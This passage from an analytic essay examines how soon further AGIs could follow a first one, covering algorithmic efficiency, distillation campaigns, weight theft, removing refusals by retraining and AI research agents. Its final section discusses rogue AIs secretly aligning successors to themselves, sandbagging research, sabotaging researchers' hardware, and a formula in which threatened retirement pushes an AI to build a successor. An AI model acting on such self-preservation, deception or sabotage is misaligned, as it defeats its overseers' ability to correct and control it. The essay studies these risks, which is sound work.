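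The two studies differ in how they treat distilled models, which learn from the output of a stronger one. Ho and colleagues left them out to isolate the effect of compute, while Scher included them because a developer who is catching up can use whatever already exists. Distillation can greatly reduce the compute needed. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with about 3 per cent of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. One commenter objected to Scher's measure for leaving out such earlier compute, arguing that OpenAI could not have made GPT-5 without first using roughly 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP on GPT-4.5. The objection is fair as a point about the total compute that progress requires. But whoever builds a second AGI does so after somebody else has trained the first, so Scher's measure is more relevant here, provided the later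 builder can get access to the first AGI's output.

However, Scher's numbers are very noisy. The yearly gain was about twofold at one level of ability and 30,000-fold at another. Ho's essay explains how such results arise. GPT-5 appeared about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and took roughly a fifth of the compute. A fivefold saving every month would compound to a gain of 5¹², or 244 million, over a year. The comparison probably shows that xAI had used compute inefficiently. A critic suspected that two such inefficient models accounted for Scher's whole result, but withdrew the claim after Scher removed them and the average gain fell only to 44-fold, while the median stayed at 16-fold.

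Other objections are harder to answer. Newer developers may train with particular benchmarks in mind, or their training data may contain the answers. Newer models also reason at length before answering, which moves some of the compute from training to use. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who worked on the benchmark study with Ho, expected real catch-up to be slower than Scher's method suggests, but he agreed that 3 was too low. He and Scher then made similar forecasts about DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model from September 2025 that took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher expected that a year later somebody would match its score with a twentieth of that compute, and Shah expected a thirteenth. Artificial Analysis has since revised its index, which they used to measure the score, so the forecasts are now hard to check.

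Scher himself expected a 20-fold gain in the following year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true value lay between 2 and 200. Ho expects a 10-fold gain, with a range of 2 to 50, and says his estimate might change for trivial reasons.

### Gains that appear only in large runs

Ho and colleagues assume that a better method saves the same share of compute in a small run as in a large one, and say they lack the data to check. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small language models and removing improvements from the past decade. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10. Adding published estimates for other improvements brought the total to less than a factor of 100. Ho's 2024 paper had implied a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

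Most of the difference seems to come from two changes whose benefit grows with the size of the run. One was the move from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to transformers. The other was a correction in 2022 to how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training data. In the experiments, an LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the move to transformers alone is projected to reduce the compute needed by a factor of 352. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that developers with large budgets gained far more from better algorithms than developers with small budgets did. In runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain from better algorithms over a decade may have been only about 20-fold, less than the gain from better chips.

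The largest transformer tested was tiny, with 29 million weights, and the projection to large runs spans about five orders of magnitude. It also leaves out recent methods for training models to reason. Still, the finding has two consequences for a further AGI.

Past values of g may overstate future ones. In a hypothetical example from Byrnes, developers adopt the transformer in 2018 and then only make their training runs bigger. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows tenfold as the runs grow, the usual method records a tenfold improvement in algorithms, although the algorithms have not changed. To build a second AGI with less compute, a developer has to improve on the methods that produced the first one, not just on those of 2012. This objection applies most to estimates over long periods. It mostly doesn't apply to Scher's, because he compares recent models with each other.

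There may also be a floor. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates an extreme case with the formula

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute. Say that the first AGI has A = 100 and T = 10,000, for a capability of 1,000,000. Doubling A halves the compute that a later builder needs for the same capability, but only until A and T meet at 1,000. Better algorithms then stop helping, and the need never falls below a tenth of the original. Nobody has measured whether real algorithms have such a floor, or where it would be.

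However, efficiency gains that grow with scale could also help small builders. Suppose a new design cuts the compute needed to match today's chatbots by a factor of 10, and the compute needed for AGI by a factor of 1,000. People with small budgets would gain little from the design when training small models, but they would save the factor of 1,000 if they tried to build an AGI, and that could bring one within their reach.

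Gundlach and colleagues add that limits on compute, including legal ones, might slow the discovery of better algorithms. MIRI's treaty would then work better than the formula suggests, since capping the size of runs would also reduce g. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* allows for a different explanation of their finding: researchers found methods suited to large runs because their employers were making runs larger. A cap might then lead them to look for methods suited to small runs. No country has imposed such a cap, so there is no direct evidence either way.

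### What a builder can do with public methods

A builder outside the leading companies may have to rely on what others publish. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) estimated how much compute published improvements save. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han took a published recipe for training a language model and a public collection of text, then trained small models on the combinations, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Over the period, better text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together, the improvements cut it by a factor of 1.57 a year. At that rate, the compute needed for the hypothetical AGI would take about 19 years to fall to 10²⁴ FLOP.

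Nanochat, a small model whose code is public, gives a similar picture. It matches GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, and costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware explains a factor of 6 in this roughly 600-fold drop in cost. The remaining factor of 100, over seven years, is an improvement of about 1.9 times a year. He attributes it to a mix of better data, better learning algorithms and better use of the hardware, though he admits that he has never trained a language model himself.

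Both results are probably too low for a builder who wants an AGI. They concern small models and leave out most of what developers have learned since 2024 about reinforcement learning, which Patel and Han credit with much of the recent progress. They also exclude training on text written by stronger models. But they suggest that much of the rapid catch-up Scher describes depends on things a newcomer can't download for free. A 5- to 20-fold gain per year seems reasonable for a well-staffed company that can learn from other companies' models, while a 2- or 3-fold gain seems more likely for somebody working only from published research.

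Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that the largest share of these improvements comes from better training data, and Patel and Han's experiment supports him, at least for small models. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on good data, but once it has been made, people can copy it as easily as they copy weights.

Leading companies have also become more secretive. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but revealed almost nothing about those of GPT-4 in 2023. According to Pilz and colleagues, new methods now spread mainly when employees change jobs, somebody leaks them or another team has the same idea. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how developers with small budgets catch up, accepts that secrecy could slow them down a lot, but argues that they still catch up in the long run unless shared progress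 stops altogether.

An AGI might raise g by doing AI research. In the usual model, which Ho's essay explains, doubling all the research done so far multiplies efficiency by 2ʳ. Progress by AIs improving their own software then speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1. Ho suspects that a shortage of compute would hold the process back, but still gives a roughly 15 per cent chance of a 100,000-fold gain in a single year. At that rate, the hypothetical need would drop to 10²⁴ FLOP in about nine months. At first only the AGI's owner would have these methods. The owner could use them to move further ahead, but a spy could also steal them.

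### When a leader's advantage matters

Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of better efficiency. A given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can reach it (the access effect). The same budget also buys more performance, so the people who were ahead improve too (the performance effect).

The size of the delay depends on how much less the follower can spend. If the leader's budget is R times the follower's, and the cost of a given ability falls by a factor of g × h each year, where h is the gain from cheaper chips, the follower reaches the leader's present level after

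ln R / ln(g × h) years.

With g = 6 and h = 1.4, a rival with a tenth of the leader's budget is about 1.1 years behind, and a group with a thousandth is about 3.2 years behind. The leader also advances during that time, and if both budgets stay the same, it can always afford a run R times as large as the rival's.

Whether that helps depends on what the systems are for. In a contest, such as trading on a stock market or arguing a case in court, the better system wins even if the worse one improves every year. The leader's advantage shrinks only when extra performance stops being useful. For example, computers have recognised handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so nobody gains much from a slightly better program.

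Some harms depend instead on whether a system reaches a fixed level of ability. If a certain level is enough to design a pandemic virus, a system that reaches it is just as dangerous when the leader's system is far better. The leader's system reduces the danger only if it can defend people. Pilz and colleagues are more hopeful about defending against software attacks than biological ones, because even a very capable model may not find a cure for a toxin that a somewhat weaker model designed.

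A second AGI could be dangerous by competing with the first for money, chips and influence, or by doing unacceptable damage as soon as somebody finishes it. In the first case, it starts behind and probably stays behind, as the strategy-stealing argument predicts. In the second, how soon the danger arrives depends only on the access effect.

Leaders can also increase their budgets. Pilz and colleagues note that investment by AI companies rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly among the largest. Larger budgets widen the leader's advantage in a contest, but they do not delay when a small group can afford an AGI. They may bring the first AGI sooner, which would leave more time to prepare defences before a small group has one, though the preparation would also have to start sooner.

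### How long leads have lasted

Open-weight models, which anybody can download, give a rough measure of how far other developers trail the leading ones. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that since January the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found a lag of three months and 7 points.

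Open models seem to lag further behind on some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reports a lag of about seven months on a test of visual and spatial reasoning (September 2026) and six to seven months on cyber capabilities (October 2026). Developers can also prepare their models for well-known public tests. *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference may not be real, because testers sometimes use open models through outside companies that run them badly.

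The lag used to be longer for ordinary language models. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, a machine-learning test. OpenAI introduced reasoning models in September 2024, and an open one, DeepSeek-R1, followed four months later but did not fully catch up.

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) shows both the access and performance effects. In June 2026, the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's index, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. By then, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had reached 60.

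Developers of closed models have also had similar capabilities to each other. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues found models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI among the ten most capable, all within about 0.2 units on their capability scale. The best score was rising by 0.55 units a year, so 0.2 units is about four months of progress.

These lags of a few months are consistent with the years in the table at the start of this section, because the developers that catch up within months are large. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp was a much better model than GPT-4 and took roughly a fifth of its estimated compute, but that is still far more than an amateur could pay for. If the past is a guide, the owners of the first AGI would have perhaps four to eight months before another large developer matched it, and a few years before a small group could train one from scratch. The small group would not need to wait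 that long if the large developer published its model's weights.

The lead could be longer than this if the first developer keeps its AGI private, since all these figures are measured from a model's release. If the AGI made research go ten times as fast, four months would contain more than three years of progress at the old speed, which might be enough for the kind of action Yudkowsky had in mind. Without that speedup, four months is very little time to stop every other project in the world, or even to negotiate a treaty.

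### Experiments and running copies

The formula counts only the final training run. Before that, a developer has to find out what works, which can also take a lot of compute because small tests are often misleading. Ho's essay cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good in small runs and then fail in large ones. Other ideas show their value only in larger models. Reasoning training would probably have been wasted on a model as weak as GPT-2, so nobody with only small models could have learned its value. Gundlach and colleagues make the same point about the transformer, whose advantage was modest in small runs.

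If a developer used three FLOP on experiments for every one in the final run, the project would need four times the compute in the table. This would delay a small builder by only 1.3 years if g is 3, and by nine months if g is 6. A builder with a complete, tested recipe could skip most of the experiments, but large runs break down in ways that small ones don't. Patel and Han think many improvements since 2019 were valuable mainly because they stopped training from becoming unstable or running out of memory as models grew. A small team would have to solve such problems with few experts and no chips to spare for a second attempt.

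Running the finished AGI also takes chips. In the case where g is 16, a group can train an AGI on 400 H100s after three years. If each copy needs ten chips, the group can run 40 copies, while the first developer, with 1.6 million chips, can run 160,000. Better software also reduces the compute needed to run a model, by a factor of about 3 a year according to one estimate that Scher and Byrnes both cite. After three years of such improvements, the small group could run about 1,100 copies, and the first developer could use the same improvements to run more than 4 million.

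Cheap training may even make a model more expensive to use. Scher found that Qwen3-30B-A3B cost more to run than its predecessor because it wrote many more words before answering.

So a small builder would have an AGI without the workforce that makes AGI so powerful for a large company. This would limit anyone who hopes to overtake the leader, or to take over the world by outnumbering its defenders, much more than someone who needs only one good weapon design or a few successful break-ins. Scher mentions a paper in which language models wrote working cyberattacks for about $24 each.

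## What people with AI assistance could build

A group that can't afford a large training run may still get an AGI by starting from someone else's. Otherwise it has to train a new system, perhaps with an AI doing some of the work it lacks experts for.

### Retraining published weights

If a developer publishes an AGI's weights, anyone with enough chips to run the model can try to change what it does. In one experiment, training away the refusals of Llama 2 Chat, a model from 2023, cost $200. A larger model costs more to retrain because it takes more chips to hold it.

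Experiments like that one mostly test whether a model will answer questions it used to refuse. Removing those refusals is enough for a group that wants an obedient AGI with no limits. It is much harder to give an AGI new values that it will follow in situations nobody trained it for, and a group that tried this would face the same alignment problem as the original developer. A careless attempt could produce a system that no longer does what the developer intended and doesn't reliably do what the group wants.

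Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), removed text about dangerous biology from the training data of small language models. The models then withstood 10,000 steps of further training on such text, but they could still use the missing information when somebody included it in a question. This safeguard would probably work less well for an AGI, since a system that learns about as well as a person could learn the subject by reading about it.

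### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation does not require the weights of the model being copied. The copier:

1. sends the stronger model (the teacher) a large number of tasks;
2. keeps the good answers, if possible with the reasoning behind them;
3. trains another model (the student) to produce similar answers.

The teacher can also grade the student's own attempts, providing feedback for reinforcement learning. The student picks up skills that the teacher's developer may have needed years of experiments to produce. But the student's developer doesn't learn how the teacher was built, and still needs a fairly good model to start from and chips to train it.

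The copier also chooses which answers to keep, and has no reason to keep refusals. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the safeguards on its Claude models do not carry over to a student model. The company's research found that distillation can help a student acquire dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning helps with almost everything. Even if an aligned AGI refused every harmful request, its other answers could therefore be used to train a model that refuses none of them.

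Several companies appear to be distilling other developers' models on a very large scale. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which Anthropic does not sell in China. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. By September, Anthropic had reported further campaigns by seven Chinese developers. It gave these counts for five of them, from which the daily averages follow:

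| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* describes a June letter to two US senators in which Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges by Alibaba in about six weeks, or 640,000 a day. Either the campaign grew or Anthropic got better at detecting it.

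Other American developers and the US government make similar accusations. OpenAI told a congressional committee in February that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. A joint advisory issued in September by the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), names six companies and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy. It also calls DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because the figure leaves out the true cost of the data DeepSeek took from other models.

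The advisory is imprecise about dates, though. It lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in early 2025, several months before GPT-5. Some of the listed models can only have been used for later versions.

Nobody outside these companies knows how much distillation helped them. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the gains "substantial" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, but Anthropic could not measure them precisely. The accusers also have a commercial interest, and Computer Weekly points out that people accuse the same American firms of training on other people's work without permission. The number of exchanges is good evidence that these developers found the answers worth having, but much weaker evidence of how many months of work they saved.

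### Stealing the weights

A stolen copy keeps all the original's abilities, while a distilled student may lose some. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research institute RAND set out five levels of protection. The lowest stops amateurs, the third should stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff, and the highest should stop the most capable states even when they make the theft a top priority. RAND thought protection against such states would need much more investment over several years. Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025 to stop most attackers, but did not claim it could stop the most capable states.

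AI also lets less skilled people attempt a theft. Anthropic's September report describes a political activist, several criminals and a state spy who each used AI to attack many victims. According to the report, such campaigns would have taken many skilled operators a year earlier. In one case, attackers went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, the attackers took more than a terabyte of data. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would fill one terabyte, so its size alone would not protect it.

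AI companies probably guard their weights better than the airline, the retail chain and the other victims in these cases guarded their data. But a thief only has to succeed once, and the owner can't get the weights back. The same AI tools can help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do, so it isn't clear that theft will get easier overall. It will probably get easier against companies that are slow to use the tools.

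### AI as research staff

A group that trains its own AGI will be short of experts. The most detailed public figures on how much of their work an AI can do come from Anthropic, which introduced an R&D Automation Index in September 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index's scale, which Epoch AI developed and which runs from AL0, where people work without AI, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

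Anthropic graded its own research using Slack messages and other internal records. Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5. About 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on the company's busiest internal platform.

These are a company's measurements of its own product. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, had already criticised the staff survey Anthropic used in an earlier risk report. It thought the survey gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and how its questions were framed. METR also objected that Anthropic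 had overlooked the danger that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

Even if the 26 per cent is accurate, it is a share of the work and not of the progress. Once Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code, human review of that code became the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This is an example of Amdahl's law. If a fraction p of a job becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes

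1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

times faster. For example, if writing code takes 60 per cent of the time and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole job gets only about 2.2 times faster. Anthropic has expert staff to do the remaining 40 per cent. An outside group may have nobody who can.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how AI agents handle a whole research project. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and money for computing. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders rejected both of the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

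The agents' main weakness was judgement. They dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours and tested ideas on small datasets they had picked by hand or made up. They asked for AI reviews dozens of times and never received an acceptance. The reviewers raised many of the problems the human authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They also spent less than half their budget. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, almost all the same faults appeared.

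Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written the work. They may also have preferred their own approach. Stronger models have come out since, so the result may not hold for long. But it fits other evidence that agents do much better when a computer can check their progress. Kirgis and colleagues cite a project by Prime Intellect in which agents searched for faster ways to train a small language model and beat the human baseline. They also cite OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.6 Sol helped train a smaller model after its initial training and saved researchers several weeks, though OpenAI didn't mention this in Sol's 81-page system card.

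Somebody building a second AGI mostly has to reproduce something that already works. That doesn't take a publishable idea, so the failures are less reassuring here than they may seem. AI systems have become good at a simple version of such reproduction. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that their scores on CORE-Bench, which tests whether they can reproduce a paper's results from its code and data, rose from about 20 per cent in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later.

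However, nobody is likely to publish the code and data behind an AGI. The group would also have to fix its training run when something broke. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that recent models often fail at complex debugging, even though they generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem. Today's AI could provide an outside group with plenty of engineering labour, but the group would still need a few people who know what to try and can tell when a run is failing. An AGI would presumably be better at that too.

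### Whether people or chips are the limit

If AI can do the work of scarce researchers, a group with enough money may be limited mainly by how many chips it can get. Chip controls would then matter more, because a lack of expertise would no longer stop anyone. But the same AI might find ways to train an AGI with far fewer chips, which would make the controls less effective.

Which effect is stronger depends partly on whether extra researchers can make up for missing chips. One estimate cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* puts researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of developing a model. Suppose that staff contribute a third of research progress and chips two-thirds, and that AI gives a group 100 times as much research labour (L) while its chips for experiments (E) stay the same. With both starting at 1, the result depends on how they combine:

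| Relationship between staff and chips | Research progress | Result with L = 100 and E = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Each can fully replace the other | L/3 + 2E/3 | 34 times faster |
| Each can partly replace the other | L^(1/3) × E^(2/3) | 4.6 times faster |
| Neither can replace the other | The smaller of L and E | No faster |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. Whitfill and Wu tried to find out from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that their results were inconclusive. It suggests that companies could randomly vary how much staff and computing each team gets or, more cheaply, ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff or twice the chips.

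Chips may matter a great deal. According to one estimate, 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs, and most of the rest went into experiments. If an outside group needed the same proportions, its whole project would take ten times the compute of its final run. AIs doing research, unlike human researchers, also need chips to run on. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. A group with only a few hundred chips would have to divide them between its AI researchers and their experiments.

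It could avoid some of this by renting an AI that runs on somebody else's chips. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues used less than $1,500 worth of Claude in six days. At that rate, running one for a year would cost at most about $91,000, not counting its experiments. Many groups could afford that, and limits on how many chips a group can own don't affect renting.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also offers a way to ask whether better algorithms could make up for a fixed supply of chips. It calls progress self-sustaining if AI capabilities improve at an accelerating rate without any growth in human labour or compute. In its simplified model, this happens when

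(return to research) × (effect of capability on research) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1.

The first term is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The third is about 6.5 when ability is measured on Epoch AI's index. The second must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index must make research at least 15 per cent more productive.

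The actual gain seems to be smaller. Anthropic's engineers estimated that an AI 16 points above the first model released with Claude Code made them four times as productive. That is about 9 per cent a point, compounded, and their estimate is probably too high. The calculation is very rough, and the gain per point seems to be rising, but it suggests that AI help is not yet strong enough for a developer to keep accelerating with the same chips and staff.

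AI could also greatly reduce the compute needed for one part of training without reducing it for another. Suppose training has two necessary parts that each use half the compute. If AI cuts the compute for one of them by a factor of 100, the total falls to 50.5% of the original, so the group still needs about half its original chips. The current strengths of AI agents may lead to such uneven gains, because software that trains a small model faster is easier to test than a new design that works only at large scale.

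Chinese developers have many skilled researchers but fewer chips, so their results offer some evidence of whether good researchers can largely make up for a shortage of chips. A Federal Reserve analysis cited by Just Security, a law and policy publication, gives the United States about 74 per cent of the world's high-end AI computing power and China 14 per cent, yet the best Chinese models trail the American ones by only months. Just Security also cites a suggestion from the Brookings Institution that large-scale distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, may partly explain why the gap is so small. If so, the Chinese companies have benefited from the American chips that trained the models they copy, and their results are weaker evidence that researchers can make up for a shortage of chips.

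Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for export controls, since a developer needs advanced chips to distill on a large scale. That is partly right, but a limit on chips holds back a developer who copies an existing model much less than one who starts from nothing.

On present evidence, a group training an AGI from scratch seems to be limited more by chips than by researchers, at least for the first few years. AI help eases a shortage of researchers as soon as the group can rent or download a good model, but finding ways to use less compute requires experiments, which themselves take chips and time. Chip controls would therefore probably matter most soon after the first AGI appears, and then become less effective faster than past rates of progress suggest.

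### Refusals and account checks

The owner of an AGI can refuse to help with some projects and close the accounts of people who misuse it. Strong safeguards seem to deter some copiers. Anthropic reports that Zhipu tried to extract cyber skills from Claude Fable and gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. But Zhipu then turned to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model, whose safeguards it considered weaker. One careful developer can't achieve much if its rivals sell similar abilities with fewer checks.

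Closing accounts tends to work only briefly. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved to a second group. Klein says there is no immediate "silver bullet". The three US security agencies recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected copiers, which could make distillation less worthwhile. But a developer that wrongly suspects a paying customer would give that customer worse answers.

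Stopping people from using an AGI as a researcher is even harder than stopping distillation. Distillation stands out because it involves millions of similar requests, whereas a few agents helping a small team use too little computing time to attract attention. According to Anthropic, Alibaba also used Claude to build tools for developing its own models and to research new designs. A developer could make its AGI refuse to help with any AI research, but it would lose many honest customers, and others could still disguise the work as ordinary programming.

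Keeping the AGI private is more effective. Anthropic said it had seen no attempts to distill Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it does not offer to the general public. But a private AGI earns less, and its owner would have to accept that for as long as the danger lasted.

None of these measures works on open models, because people who run their own copies don't need an account and the developer can't see their requests. Open models can also spread abilities taken from closed ones. The security agencies say Moonshot used a large amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and anyone can now download Kimi K3's weights.

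## Whether a rogue or weakly aligned AI could build another

An AI might also build an AGI that nobody asked for. How likely this is depends on whether the AI would have a reason to and could get the chips.

### Why an AI might avoid making a successor

Whatever an AI is trying to achieve, a more capable system could probably achieve more of it. For this reason, *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, concludes that AIs able to improve themselves probably will.

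Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues the opposite. Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, starts from the usual reasons for people to fear a highly capable AI, which are that its goals may differ from theirs and that it would be better than they are at getting its way. An AI that is thinking of building a more capable AI has the same reasons to fear it. (He uses words like "fear" as shorthand for how such a system would act, and his argument doesn't require AIs to have feelings.)

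His main example is an AI that makes paper clips and considers building a better one. It could try to keep the successor on its side in several ways:

- **Give it a different job.** If the successor's job is to collect steel, it may dismantle the machines the first AI runs on.
- **Give it a copy of the same goal.** If each AI gets credit only for the clips it makes itself, the two will compete for metal.
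- **Have both work towards one shared total.** This looks safer, but training does not reliably give an AI the goal that it rewards. The first AI may have earned its rewards by bending wire and come to value bending. The successor may discover that casting clips is faster and come to value casting. It makes more clips, but the first AI never cared about clips as such.

Researchers call this kind of mismatch goal misgeneralisation, and they have observed it in simple systems. In one experiment, an AI in a virtual world earned rewards for opening chests, each of which required a key. Keys were scarce during training, so the AI learned to collect every one it could. When the researchers later gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still gathered all the keys before opening the last chest.

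An AI that had learned to value bending could not simply write that goal into its successor, because its goals are spread across billions of weights that neither it nor anyone else can yet interpret. *AI 2027 Response*, a commentary on the scenario by Kokotajlo and others, also doubts that anyone could easily extract a model's values and transplant them. It suggests that two rival AIs might fight rather than risk building a joint successor.

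Exact copies are safer, since they begin with the same goals. Salib thinks they could still become rivals if the goal refers to the AI itself, as in "maximise the metal that I bend". He expects many goals to be like this, because training usually rewards a system for what it does, not for what others do. An AI could also keep its weights and run them on faster chips. He considers this fairly low-risk for the AI, although a much faster mind might end up with different priorities, and people might notice if the AI had to build a chip factory.

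### Which abilities come first

Salib's argument applies only to an AI that can see the danger and can't yet remove it. What happens therefore depends on the order in which AIs become able to improve themselves, to recognise the risk and to align a successor. He considers all six orders, which come down to four patterns:

| Order | What the AI does | Salib's initial rating of the danger |
|---|---|---|
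| Improve, recognise the risk, align | Improves itself for a while, then stops until it can align a successor | Moderate |
| Improve, align, recognise the risk | Improves itself without stopping | High |
| Recognise the risk, then the other two in either order | Waits until it can both improve and align | Low |
| Align, then the other two in either order | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |

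He thinks AIs will most likely recognise the risk first, then become able to improve themselves, and learn to align successors last. Most people can understand why a superintelligence might be dangerous, but few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off around human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". If alignment were easier than self-improvement, people would probably solve it soon as well, so he thinks the orderings rated "high" are less alarming than they look.

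Salib first posted the paper in May 2023, when AI systems did little research. They now do much more, but under people's instructions, so their work is weak evidence of what they would choose to do. By Salib's argument, an AI also has reason to wait only until it learns to align successors to its own goals, and those goals may be bad for everyone else.

An AI also doesn't need a complete solution to alignment before it changes anything. It could make small changes to a copy, test the copy in isolation and keep a backup. Human developers do roughly the same, and the method would fail for the AI, as it would for them, if the copy behaved well only during tests. Other improvements, such as better tools or more chips, hardly threaten the AI's goals. Salib's reasoning is strongest for a large new training run, which is also the kind of project most likely to produce an AGI with different values.

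An AI that accepted this reasoning would not want people to build a more capable AI either. Salib suggests that several AIs might cooperate to prevent it, for example by corrupting researchers' data or damaging their hardware. He says this could save humanity from building a superintelligence. It would resemble a pivotal act, but the AIs would act for their own reasons, and nobody could count on them to stop there.

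### When the reluctance fails

*AI 2027* describes an AI that decides to build a successor anyway. In the scenario, a company called OpenBrain uses an AI researcher, Agent-4, that has come to value research progress, knowledge and influence, and doesn't care about people's preferences. OpenBrain tells Agent-4 to design the next model, Agent-5, and align it with the company's rules, but Agent-4 plans to align Agent-5 with itself instead.

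At first, Agent-4 knows little more than people do about how goals form inside an AI, and it can't say which of its many conflicting drives are its real goals. But 300,000 copies of it work on the problem at about 60 times human speed. They postpone most of the philosophical questions and build Agent-5 around a single aim, to make the world safe for Agent-4. Meanwhile, Agent-4 deliberately does poor work on any research that might expose it or lead to its replacement by something it doesn't control.

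AI 2027 is consistent with Salib's argument, since Agent-4 builds a successor only because it can solve its own alignment problem. AI 2027 assumes this ability, but it does give a reason why an AI might solve the problem before its human supervisors do, which is that the AI has far more research labour and can hide what it learns.

An AI might also take the risk without a solution. Companies replace their models every few months, so one that builds nothing may soon lose all its influence. Let q be the chance that its goals survive if it does nothing, p the chance that a successor would share them, and V how many times more the successor could do for those goals. Building is then the better bet if

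p × V > q.

Suppose an AI thinks a successor would have a 30 per cent chance of sharing its goals. If the successor could achieve no more than the AI can now (V = 1), the AI should not build it when its own chance of staying in use, q, is 90 per cent, but should when its developer is about to retire it and q is only 10 per cent. If the successor could achieve five times as much, the AI should build it even when q is 90 per cent, since 0.3 × 5 is more than 0.9. The formula leaves out the harm a hostile successor could do to things the AI already values, so it somewhat overstates the case for building. Still, it suggests that a threat of replacement could make a cautious AI reckless.

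Other AIs may have no lasting goals to protect. An AI that cares only about its current task loses nothing if the next model has different values. If some AIs refuse to build successors and others are willing, the willing ones will build them.

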